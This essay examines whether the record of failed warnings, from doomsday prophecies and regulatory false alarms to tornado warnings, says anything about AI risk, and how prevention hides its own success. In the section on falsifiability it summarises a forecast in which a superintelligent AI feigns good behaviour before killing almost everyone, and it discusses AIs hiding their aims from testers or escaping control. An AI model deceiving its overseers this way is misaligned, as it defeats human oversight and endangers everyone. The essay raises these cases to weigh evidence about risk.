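Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may be weaker than the critics need. The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that his opponent, the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Mueller disputes an estimate of 10% within a decade. People who give these figures already believe that humanity will probably survive. To disagree with them, a critic has to show that the chance is far below 10%, and a base rate of "less than half" is not enough to show that.

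### How many of the old prophecies failed

Palladium's essay covers eight predictions before AI: that civilisation would fall to modern warfare, nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming. None has come true, but not all failed in the same way.

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The war happened, so we can compare his warning with the result. He was right about the danger but greatly overestimated it. Bombers destroyed cities, but according to Palladium those cities recovered, and the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century.

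The three nuclear predictions concern what a nuclear war would do. Nobody has fought one since 1945, so the predictions are untested, like the warning about grey goo, and the absence of a nuclear war is not evidence against them. Palladium does offer some relevant evidence against nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as forecasters had expected.

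Predictions of famine and exhausted resources mostly failed. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich forecast in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s, but food and metals have since become more abundant. The warnings of famine may have prevented some of the harm they predicted, since they helped to spur farm research.

Pollution is the oddest entry because, by Palladium's own account, people acted on the warning and reduced the harm. Palladium counts it as a failed prophecy because "the normal operation of industry" could solve it, but then explains that most wealthy countries made industry clean up during the 1970s. It lists acid rain and the gases that destroyed ozone among the problems now solved. Global warming, the last of the eight, is still under way.

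That leaves one warning that clearly failed, two that mostly failed, one partly averted harm, one unfinished case and three untested warnings. Mueller's list has a similar difficulty. To explain why the predicted nuclear war never came, he quotes a New York Times editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint kept the peace, the danger may have been real, and the people who warned of it may deserve some of the credit. This defence does not cover Morgenthau, who thought nothing could prevent the war. The absence of war counts against him, as the uneventful New Year of 2000 counted against Gary North.

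Suppose, though, that all eight predictions had been fair and independent tests. If each had a one-in-three chance of coming true, all eight would fail only 4% of the time, so the record would be strong evidence that such predictions come true less than a third of the time. If each had a 10% chance, all eight would fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and that figure would fall below 5% only after 29 failures in a row. Eight failures are therefore too few to refute an estimate of 10%.

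### How responses distort the count

Warnings that people act on cause a further problem. Suppose that 40 of 100 warnings concern real dangers, and that people act on 30 of these and on 12 of the 60 false warnings. Acting on a real warning prevents the harm 80% of the time, and a real danger always causes harm if nobody responds.

| Warnings | Number | Followed by harm | Quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
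| Real and heeded | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Real and unheeded | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| False and heeded | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| False and unheeded | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 84 |

Harm follows only 16 of the 100 warnings, so a critic who counts disasters will conclude that 16% were right, when in fact 40% were.

The critic might try to correct this by leaving out every warning that people heeded. That leaves 58 warnings, and harm followed 10 of them, or about 17%. The correction barely helps, because people in this example heeded three-quarters of the real warnings and only a fifth of the false ones, so leaving out the heeded warnings removes most of the real dangers from the count.

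A defender of warnings can make the opposite mistake by counting every heeded warning as correct. Adding those 42 warnings to the 10 unheeded ones that were followed by harm gives 52% of all the warnings.

In 36 cases, people heeded the warning and no harm followed. We can't tell from outcomes alone that 24 of these warnings were real and 12 were false, only that between 16% and 52% of all the warnings were right. That range widens as people get better at preventing harm. Narrowing it takes evidence about each case, such as the clock tests for Y2K or the measurements of chlorine over Antarctica.

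Leaving out the heeded warnings can also make the rate too high. Suppose people heeded only 10 of the 40 real warnings but 30 of the 60 false ones. The unheeded group would then contain 30 real dangers and 30 false ones, a rate of 50%. This could happen if frightening stories attract attention whether or not they are true. The American government began a national programme against swine flu within weeks but took half a century to restrict leaded petrol. If people were equally likely to heed real and false warnings, the unheeded ones would give the correct rate of 40%. Using this method therefore requires knowing how well people tell real warnings from false ones.

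### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The example assumes a complete list of warnings, which nobody has. Real lists usually come from people arguing for a position. Critics of regulation collect warnings about harms that never occurred, and the European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, in 2001, contained only warnings that governments had failed to heed.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked the critics' lists. They searched for claims of "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases, most of them from four publications.

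The researchers called a case a false positive only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67–95%. For each case, they looked for a verdict from an international scientific panel. If there was none, they turned to national agencies, and then to journal articles.

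Hansen and Tickner published the full list in 2013. The numbers below come from adding up its entries.

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or wildlife were exposed to it | 28 | Depletion of the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators took no action | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
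| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critics considered one harm and left out others | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | The case met both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were the 1976 swine flu programme, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. The United States required a cancer warning on saccharin from 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that it did so through a mechanism that does not seem to matter in humans. American regulators also approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, though international reviews later found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US government planned for extra planting because it expected the blight to ruin much of the harvest,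 as it had the year before. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather.

The critics' lists of failed warnings included acid rain and ozone depletion, even though scientists had measured the ozone damage and traced its cause. The ozone entry is the clearest evidence that averted harms get recorded as false alarms.

Acid rain is a more complicated case. A US federal assessment in 1996 found that it had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests at high altitude in the eastern states, and warned that more damage could follow if pollution did not fall. But the assessment found no known damage to most forests. The danger was real, but critics who had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health were right about most forests. Classifying acid rain as a real risk therefore does not show whether a particular warning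 about it was exaggerated.

### Cox's objections

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, published in the same journal a few months later, called it an excellent idea to measure how often precaution produces false alarms. But he argued that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. He listed six things that they had treated as grounds for doing so:

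- A company's own actions had contaminated its product.
- Nobody knew of a level of exposure below which the substance had no effect on health.
- A threat had occurred.
- Regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions, setting an upper limit on the risk, and the audit treated these as the true values.
- Regulators had assumed that children would swallow contaminated soil, and the audit treated this as evidence that fears about dioxin, an industrial poison, were justified.
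- Researchers had claimed a statistical link between an exposure and a disease, sometimes an ambiguous one, and the audit treated it as a proven cause.

Cox concluded that such criteria could classify even non-existent risks as real. That could explain why the audit found so few false positives, even if many more existed.

Most of these objections are about confusing possible harm with demonstrated harm. A drink may contain too little of a contaminant to hurt anybody, and not knowing a safe dose is different from knowing that small doses are harmful. Some entries support Cox's suspicion. For example, the audit lists monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators widely permit, as a real risk. But his objections move the disputed cases from "real" to "uncertain", not to "false alarm", and they hardly affect ozone depletion, where the evidence is strong.

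The standards were also uneven. A case counted as a false positive only if there was high confidence that no harm existed, which scientists seldom have. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. An article on the website of Cambridge Network, a British business group, adds that the auditors decided when confidence was high enough. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but maintain that few of the alleged false positives were genuine.

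### Why 4 in 88 is not a base rate

The audit's figure of fewer than 5% measures how often critics' accusations of false alarm met a strict standard. It doesn't show what share of all warnings are false, because the auditors started with cases that somebody had already called false alarms, not with a sample of warnings. Using the figure as a base rate is like estimating how often courts convict innocent people by looking only at convictions that went to appeal.

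The definition also excludes some obvious false alarms, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the twelve scientists behind the original study withdrew its interpretation, but some parents still refused the vaccine. The audit did not count the claim as a false positive because no regulator had restricted the vaccine.

Of the 88 cases, 32 were unresolved, which is more than a third. If all 32 turned out to be harmless, false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. The audit refutes the claim that all 88 cases were failures, but it can't be used to estimate how many warnings in general come true.

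The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his 2004 book, describes his use of 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. Edward Lawless had earlier collected these cases because they were controversial. With some thirty years of extra evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

That is 58%, so the first premise is false for this group. With only 31 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Mazur also had to decide which warnings counted as valid, and some of Cox's objections to the audit could also be raised here. The warnings were about pesticides, drugs and food, none of which could have ended civilisation.

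### Which earlier warnings resemble AI

The choice of comparison group can change the answer completely, as a long-running argument about coffee shows. *The doomers were right*, a 2025 blog post by algon33, sets out the usual argument against such warnings, which is that people once feared coffee shops would destroy the social order, television would stop people reading and machines would put textile workers out of work, yet the world has thrived. The post notes that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, had compared fears of AI doom with fears about coffee.

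Scott Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and said he could not find a version of it that worked. As he saw it, the argument was that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. But people have also worried about things that turned out badly, and the example gives no reason to group AI with coffee rather than with those. He considered whether people who make the argument might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies.

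Alexander is right that one example proves nothing. A sceptic can answer that coffee is just one example from a long list, but then somebody has to count the warnings on that list. Some of them came true, such as the warning that machines would put hand weavers out of work. algon33's own reply to the argument is that the old doomers were right.

The groups discussed so far give very different results.

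| Comparison group | Record | Why it may mislead about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fears of everyday novelties, such as coffee | Mostly harmless | People pick the examples that now sound silly |
| Mazur's controversies, 1948–71 | 18 of 31 valid | The harms were limited |
| Alleged regulatory false positives | 4 of 88 confirmed | Every case was already under suspicion |
| Palladium's predicted ends of civilisation | None of 8 came true | Half are untested or unfinished |

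Much of the difference comes from the size of the harm. A warning that criminals will use AI for fraud, or that a chatbot will give dangerous medical advice, is like the ones Mazur studied, which often come true. A warning of human extinction belongs with those on Palladium's list, none of which has come true. Warnings about AI are therefore too varied to share one base rate. Failed predictions of apocalypse are no reason to doubt a warning about fraud, and a true warning about fraud does little to support a prediction of extinction. The short record of warnings about AI itself, on GPT-2 and the 2024 deepfakes, also concerns limited harms.

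People who fear AI can choose a convenient comparison group too. They sometimes point out that animals often fared terribly when they met more capable humans, as did weaker societies when they met well-armed empires. But in making this comparison they assume that AI will be a rival with aims of its own, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be right if they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference, so hype is not evidence that a warning is false.

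Warnings about AI show a mixture of these signs. Many come from leading researchers, but the predictions of extinction are usually personal estimates given in interviews and open letters, at a time when the news is full of other fears about AI. An experiment in which a model deceives its users would deserve more weight, based on Mazur's findings, than the experimenter's guess at the chance of extinction. His pattern has exceptions, though. Rachel Carson wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist, outside any scientific institution, and her warning was one of the most important in his sample.

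Critics also compare forecasts made with very different levels of confidence. Morgenthau called nuclear war inevitable, while most people who warn about AI give a probability. If the predicted event doesn't happen, a forecast made with certainty was wrong, but a 10% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Mueller finds this too convenient, writing that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists can "proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right".

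The joke points to a real weakness, because nobody can tell from one event whether 10% was a good estimate, but a forecaster who said 10% would not have been 90% right. The usual test is to take many events that were given a 10% chance and check whether about a tenth of them happened, and no such collection exists for the end of the world. In an earlier essay, Pinker objected that because nobody can replay history thousands of times, a tiny probability only expresses the assessor's "subjective confidence". The same objection applies to a sceptic's estimate of one in 10,000.

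The same warning can belong to both groups. A critic can present the 1976 swine flu warning as a confident prediction that failed by quoting the health secretary, who wrote as if the pandemic were certain, or as a reasonable gamble by quoting the vaccine advisers, who privately thought it unlikely.

### Nobody records an extinction

A Wall Street Journal column carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima remarks that humanity "(so far)" has survived the atom bomb, genetic engineering and its own pollution. Every historian will find that their own species has survived, whether the dangers it faced were slight or enormous, because extinction would have left nobody to write the history. This is called an observer selection effect.

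If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets face a 1% risk of extinction over a century, and those of another 1,000 face a 50% risk, about 990 of the safer planets and 500 of the dangerous ones will still have historians when the century ends. None of these historians will find an extinction in their planet's record, so they cannot use that record to tell which kind of planet they live on.

Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. Some think it is not, because the historians could not have observed anything else. John Leslie countered with the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death either, but he would be foolish not to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If Leslie is right, a historian who began with no idea which kind of planet it was should now put the chance of living on a safe one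 at 990 in 1,490, or 66%. A spotless record is then some reassurance, but much less than it seems.

The effect applies only to dangers that would have left no one to record them. Historians elsewhere would have recorded the destruction of European civilisation by war, and billions of people would have survived the famines that Ehrlich predicted. Most of the predictions on Mueller's list could have come true and left people to record them, so the effect does not explain their failure.

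Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so they provide better evidence than disasters that kill everyone. If a technology were likely to kill everyone, it would usually cause smaller disasters first, so their absence would be reassuring. But some warnings about AI describe a system that would deliberately avoid causing them.

### Whether anything could count against the warnings

Someone who defends AI warnings can explain the absence of a predicted harm in four ways. The response may have worked, the technology may not have arrived, the forecast may have given only a probability, or the disaster might have left no witnesses. Each explanation is sometimes correct. But the sceptics' best reply is that together they could be used to defend any warning, including a foolish one. People have little reason to believe a warning if no outcome could count against it.

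*AI 2027*, the forecast that opens Pinker's essay, shows why this worries sceptics. Alexander and his co-authors published it in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and behaves well until "it looks like alignment was solved". Then, in 2030, it releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. Because the dangerous AI in this story behaves just as a safe one would for as long as it needs to, years of good behaviour could not reassure anyone who believed the story.

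The forecast does make other claims that people can check. At publication it gave 2027 as the single most likely year, although its median estimates were somewhat later, so slow progress would count against it. An AI with hidden aims might also reveal them in tests, for example by acting differently when it had reason to think nobody was watching. If careful tests kept finding no such behaviour, the warning should lose support. If its defenders then claimed that the AI was always too clever for the tests, the sceptics would be right to call the warning unfalsifiable.

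As with the older warnings, each of these explanations needs evidence beyond the absence of a disaster. Anyone who claims that safety work has already prevented an AI disaster needs evidence comparable to the measurements that support the Montreal Protocol.

The sceptics' argument has a similar flaw. "Every warning of the end of the world has been wrong" will remain true until one is right, so another year without a catastrophe can never count against it. Freitas-Groff (2018) replied to Pinker's earlier writing on AI in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, arguing that a history of mistaken predictions cannot justify dismissing every such worry. He agreed with Pinker that AI deserves resources only if the risk is serious, but thought the case for a small risk was good enough to justify at least a modest effort.

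People who disagree about the risk from AI could make their views easier to test by saying in advance what evidence about AI itself, rather than about past warnings, would change their minds. In 1976, a vaccine adviser asked officials to say in advance what would change theirs. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could say how many years AI systems would have to work unsupervised, without any serious attempt to escape control, before they would halve their estimate. Someone who puts it at 0.1% could say how many times testers would have to catch an AI hiding its aims before they would raise theirs to 1%.

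## What the paradox does to support for precaution

Tabarrok expects people who mistake good management for overreaction to trust the next alarm less. If he is right, each successful precaution makes later ones harder to fund. Researchers have tested two versions of this idea by studying whether voters give little credit for prevention and whether people stop heeding warnings after several seem false. Most of the evidence concerns storms and floods, which happen often enough to provide thousands of cases.

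### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward presidents for protecting them from natural disasters. They matched results from about 3,100 counties in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters, such as compensating farmers for ruined crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training.

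Because counties differ in many ways, the researchers compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings. When relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in that county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending won no votes that they could detect. Given the margin of error, an increase in preparedness spending could still have won a few votes, but at most about a sixth as many as the same percentage increase in relief.

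Yet preparedness was a much better investment. A 1% increase in spending cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage during the next four-year election cycle, or about $7 for every dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar saved about $15 when later years are included. These estimates are imprecise. The margin of error around the $7 runs from under $2 to about $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent.

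Voters could ignore preparedness for several reasons, so these results do not prove the prevention paradox, although they are often taken as proof. One possible reason, which the researchers suggested but did not test directly, is that nobody can see what a disaster would have done without the preparations. They found that relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won none, although anyone could see the result. Voters may therefore have been rewarding payments to themselves, and almost no preparedness money went to individuals.

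Voters sometimes pay for prevention after a disaster elsewhere shows them the danger. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood defences. The measure won easily even in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from it directly. But such concern may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but not by enough to explain a fall of that size.

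### Surveys that find strong support for prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care only about relief. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69% preferred prevention to relief and 20% preferred relief. Most also wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes. Some respondents brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it, which suggests they were not just agreeing with a sensible-sounding option.

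Other surveys had similar results. Kim's *Prevention or Relief?*, an American experiment with 397 participants, found no evidence that people favoured relief. Gilens and colleagues also reinterpret a survey by Bechtel and Mannino that asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave $48 million to preparation. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the government actually spent about six cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief.

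Both sets of findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted after real spending that many of them had probably never heard of. The survey respondents were told about prevention and then asked what they thought of it. News reports cover relief because it follows a dramatic event, while work on a drainage channel gets little attention. Research cited by Gilens and colleagues also found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Legislators therefore have little reason to publicise prevention.

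Ballot measures help to separate these explanations, because voters can read on the ballot what they are being asked to fund. Gilens and colleagues found that measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. That is better evidence of support than a survey answer, which commits the respondent to nothing. The result suggests that preparedness spending wins no detectable votes in presidential elections largely because people don't know about it.

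Informing voters about preparedness may not be enough everywhere to win their support. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, Hartmann asked people in rural Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates with different disaster policies. They favoured candidates who provided relief, even though the descriptions covered preparedness too. Hartmann proposes that voters value effective preparedness but doubt that it will work. Distrust of politicians could have a similar effect. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters cannot see politicians' motives. Even fully rational voters in the model usually re-elect leaders they know are spending too little on prevention.

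Project Impact, an American programme of the late 1990s, tried to make prevention more visible. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

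Voters seem to give little credit for prevention they don't see, but the evidence mostly suggests that this is because they never learned of the work. The prevention paradox is a different problem that affects people who do know about the response. Americans who call Y2K exaggerated, for example, have generally heard of the repairs.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with higher and lower false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between places, a tornado's expected deaths were 12–29% higher and its expected injuries 14–32% higher. This is the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it is based on deaths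 rather than on what people say they would do.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. Respondents had little idea what the local rate was and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act on a warning.

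But the survey was poorly suited to detecting an effect, because nearly everyone in it lived where the false alarm rate was very high. The average was about 88%, and some 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. Lim and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 804 people by Trainor and others, in which the local rate did predict behaviour even though people misjudged it. The casualty figures also have a weakness, because places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure.

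Hurricanes offer a closer look at individual decisions. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast before Hurricane Bertha and again, weeks later, before Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed 271 residents of two South Carolina towns, interviewing them outside shops (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*).

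The share of residents who evacuated rose from 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran, when it should have fallen if Bertha had taught people to ignore orders. Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise does not prove that the false alarm had no effect. But 76% of residents made the same choice both times, and those who stayed mostly said they thought a direct hit was unlikely or their homes were safe. Only a few complained that leaders had cried wolf.

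Dow and Cutter nevertheless concluded that officials had lost credibility. When they asked for the most reliable source of information, 15–18% of respondents named the Weather Channel, a television station, and only 6–8% named the governor's office. But Dow and Cutter had no survey from before Bertha, so they could not show that the unnecessary evacuations were the cause.

An experiment can vary the false-alarm rate while holding everything else constant. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to manage the roads of an imaginary town for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid off whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised each student when to salt, and LeClerc varied how cautious the advice was.

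In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave students advice on when to apply salt against frost. Even the best possible advice produced false alarms 64% of the time. Waiting until the chance of frost reached 40% cut that to 53%, but then the advice missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights instead of two. Very cautious and very relaxed advice both led to worse decisions. Advising salt from 30% slightly reduced false alarms but made no significant difference to decisions or to how often students followed the advice. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that telling students the probability of frost improved both.

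The experiment shows why a high false-alarm rate does not necessarily mean that forecasters are incompetent. When a missed danger costs five times as much as a precaution, most justified precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, but they still have a cost. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion.

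### From storms to new technologies

Tornado warnings come from the same agency about the same danger year after year, so people can learn from experience how much to trust them. Warnings about Y2K, the ozone layer and AI came from different experts, decades apart. Y2K could produce a cry-wolf effect about AI only if people treated experts on technology as a single source. Critics who put all such warnings on one list do something like this, but there is little reason to assume that everyone else does.

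Rarity could also make the effect worse. People see why tornado sirens exist when a real tornado eventually comes, but a technology that causes harm only once gives them no such reminder. A household can flee a hurricane on its own, whereas the response to a dangerous technology depends on governments and companies. Public memory affects that response mainly through elections and budgets, and officials may remember the past differently from voters. The 1976 swine flu programme became known as a fiasco, yet health officials vaccinated people against another swine flu in 2009.

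For these reasons, the size of the effect on tornado deaths cannot simply be carried over to AI. The memory of Y2K also does not seem to have stopped people from worrying about AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October 2026, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 68% of Americans aged 30 and over called Y2K exaggerated. If both polls had covered the same people, at least 18% would have held both views.

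This rules out the claim that the paradox prevents concern, but concern might have been greater without it. Researchers could test this by reminding a random half of a sample about Y2K before asking everyone about AI policy. Comparing people's views on the two subjects would be less informative, because someone who distrusts experts might dismiss Y2K and oppose rules on AI for that reason alone. It is also easier to think AI is moving too fast than to accept higher prices or slower products to restrain it. Voters who support disaster prevention have not always voted for politicians who provide it, and the same may be true of caution about AI.

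### Forecasts recorded in advance

People misread uneventful outcomes because they cannot see what would have happened without precautions, so a useful remedy has to give them some information about that. The easiest is to write down a forecast before anyone acts on it, with a probability, a deadline and the conditions it assumes. In 1998, for example, an engineer might have recorded a 30% chance that a payroll system would fail for more than a day if nobody repaired it, and a 2% chance if somebody did.

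After a quiet January, nobody could honestly describe that as a prediction of certain disaster. Managers could also use the record to compare the cost of the repair with the risk it was supposed to remove. But once the company had repaired the system, the outcome could test only the 2% figure. The 30% figure applied only if the system was left unrepaired, so it would still need support from other evidence.

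Probabilities can also discourage justified precautions against rare dangers. In another of LeClerc's experiments, 286 students decided whether to buy a special salt treatment for a night when the temperature might fall to 0°F (−18°C). The treatment cost $2,000, and going without it would cost $12,000 if the temperature fell that low, so it was worth buying if the chance of such cold was about 17% or more. Some students saw only the expected temperature. Others also saw either the probability of extreme cold or how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. The table shows the share who bought the treatment.

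| Chance of extreme cold | Temperature only | With probability | With comparison to a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Most students who saw a 31% probability did not buy the special treatment, though it was well worth its price. Showing students how the odds compared with those on a typical night persuaded far more of them to buy it, but also led 41% to waste money when the chance was only 10%. People who warn about a rare danger may therefore need to explain how severe the harm would be as well as how likely it is. The experiment involved one imaginary night and small sums, so people might choose differently in real disasters.

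### Tests, near misses, models and review dates

**Leaving some systems unrepaired** is the most direct way to see what would have happened without precautions. Suppose a company has 1,000 minor systems with a suspected fault and repairs all but 100, chosen at random. If five of those 100 fail, about 50 of the 1,000 would probably have failed without repairs. If none fails, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30 systems. Because the unrepaired systems may cause damage, the method suits office printers better than hospital equipment. Testing an isolated copy, as in the Y2K clock tests, is safer but shows less about how people would have coped. Neither approach works for a danger that affects the whole planet at once.

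Reports of near misses can show how close a danger came, and in earlier experiments, people became more cautious when a description made this clear. Official statistics sometimes obscure how close the danger came. The American weather service counts a tornado warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or arrives at a different time. *False alarms and close calls* argues that such categories misrepresent how many false alarms there are. A separate category for close calls would help, but its definition would have to be fixed in advance so that nobody could excuse a bad forecast by calling it a close call. Companies also have reasons to keep their near misses private, since publishing one could attract lawsuits or show attackers a weakness.

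Where scientists understand the mechanism, they can use a model to compare the world with and without a response, as they did in simulations of the ozone layer. Healy and Malhotra's estimate of $15 saved per dollar spent on preparedness makes a similar comparison using only statistics and existing records. It leaves more room for doubt, because places that received more preparedness money might have suffered less damage for some other reason. For a new technology, researchers may have neither a known mechanism nor a record to work from.

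Officials can also learn from removing a precaution, as they did when they relaxed the American rules on recombinant DNA. A government could set a date on which each rule will lapse unless someone makes a case for keeping it. Starting with the rules whose removal is easiest to reverse would limit the danger.

But the affected industry can lobby at every review, and removing a rule that was working will bring back the harm. A quiet period after removal may also be poor evidence that the rule was unnecessary. If a danger has a 2% chance of striking each year, there is a 90% chance that five years without the rule will pass quietly. Review dates are therefore most useful for dangers that would appear soon and do limited damage. They are a poor way to find out whether it is safe to release an organism or machine that nobody could recall.

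### Scoring the people who warn

Katja Grace, who writes about risks from AI on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, thinks society punishes false alarms too readily. She argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth tolerating up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. People had asked her whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about an earlier GPT model. She knew of nobody who had, but thought that rushing to deny it would mean accepting that a single unfulfilled warning is shameful. That idea could make people afraid to mention real dangers.

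Grace's arithmetic assumes that every true alarm stops the attack. If weary villagers stopped only half of the attacks, the limit would fall to 49 false alarms. Grace also accepts that alarmists should not be able to excuse any number of false alarms by saying that they never called the event likely. She proposes collecting the predictions of a person or movement and scoring them.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower averages are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 dangers a 10% chance each and two of them happen, for an average of 0.09. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so the method exposes heavy exaggeration. But a sceptic who gave all 20 dangers no chance would score 0.10, almost as well as the forecaster whose 10% matched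 the actual rate. Telling those two apart takes many more forecasts, or a method that penalises misplaced certainty more severely.

The prevention paradox can also distort the scores. If people heeded the forecaster and stopped both disasters, the forecaster's average would be 0.01 and the sceptic's would be zero, a perfect score. The sceptic would win because the forecaster's warnings had worked. A fair scorer would have to set aside forecasts about what would happen without a response, or judge them using tests and models. Forecasts of things the response cannot easily change, such as AI's abilities, are easier to score. Keeping such records takes time, and people who expect a poor score may stop making precise predictions.

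### When the paradox becomes an excuse

Anyone who wants money for a precaution can say that successful prevention never gets credit. The lack of credit may explain why people do not appreciate the work, but it does not show that the work is needed. Healy and Malhotra themselves doubted that governments underinvest in every kind of protection. They suggested that American politicians may have focused too much on airline security after the attacks of September 2001, because passengers could see it and voters rewarded it.

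The average saving can also be high when some of the spending is wasted. The $15 saving covers preparedness as a whole, but when Healy and Malhotra looked separately at programmes meant to improve the emergency response, such as training, they found no clear reduction in damage. They counted only damage to property and crops, so training may still have saved lives. Someone defending those programmes would need to count the lives saved rather than cite the savings from flood defences.

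Organisations could make such claims easier to check by publishing what a precaution will cost, how much harm they expect it to prevent, and what finding would lead them to spend less, all before they spend the money. A company that found as few date faults as Kraft did could have used that result to decide how thoroughly to check the next factory, if it had agreed beforehand how to respond.
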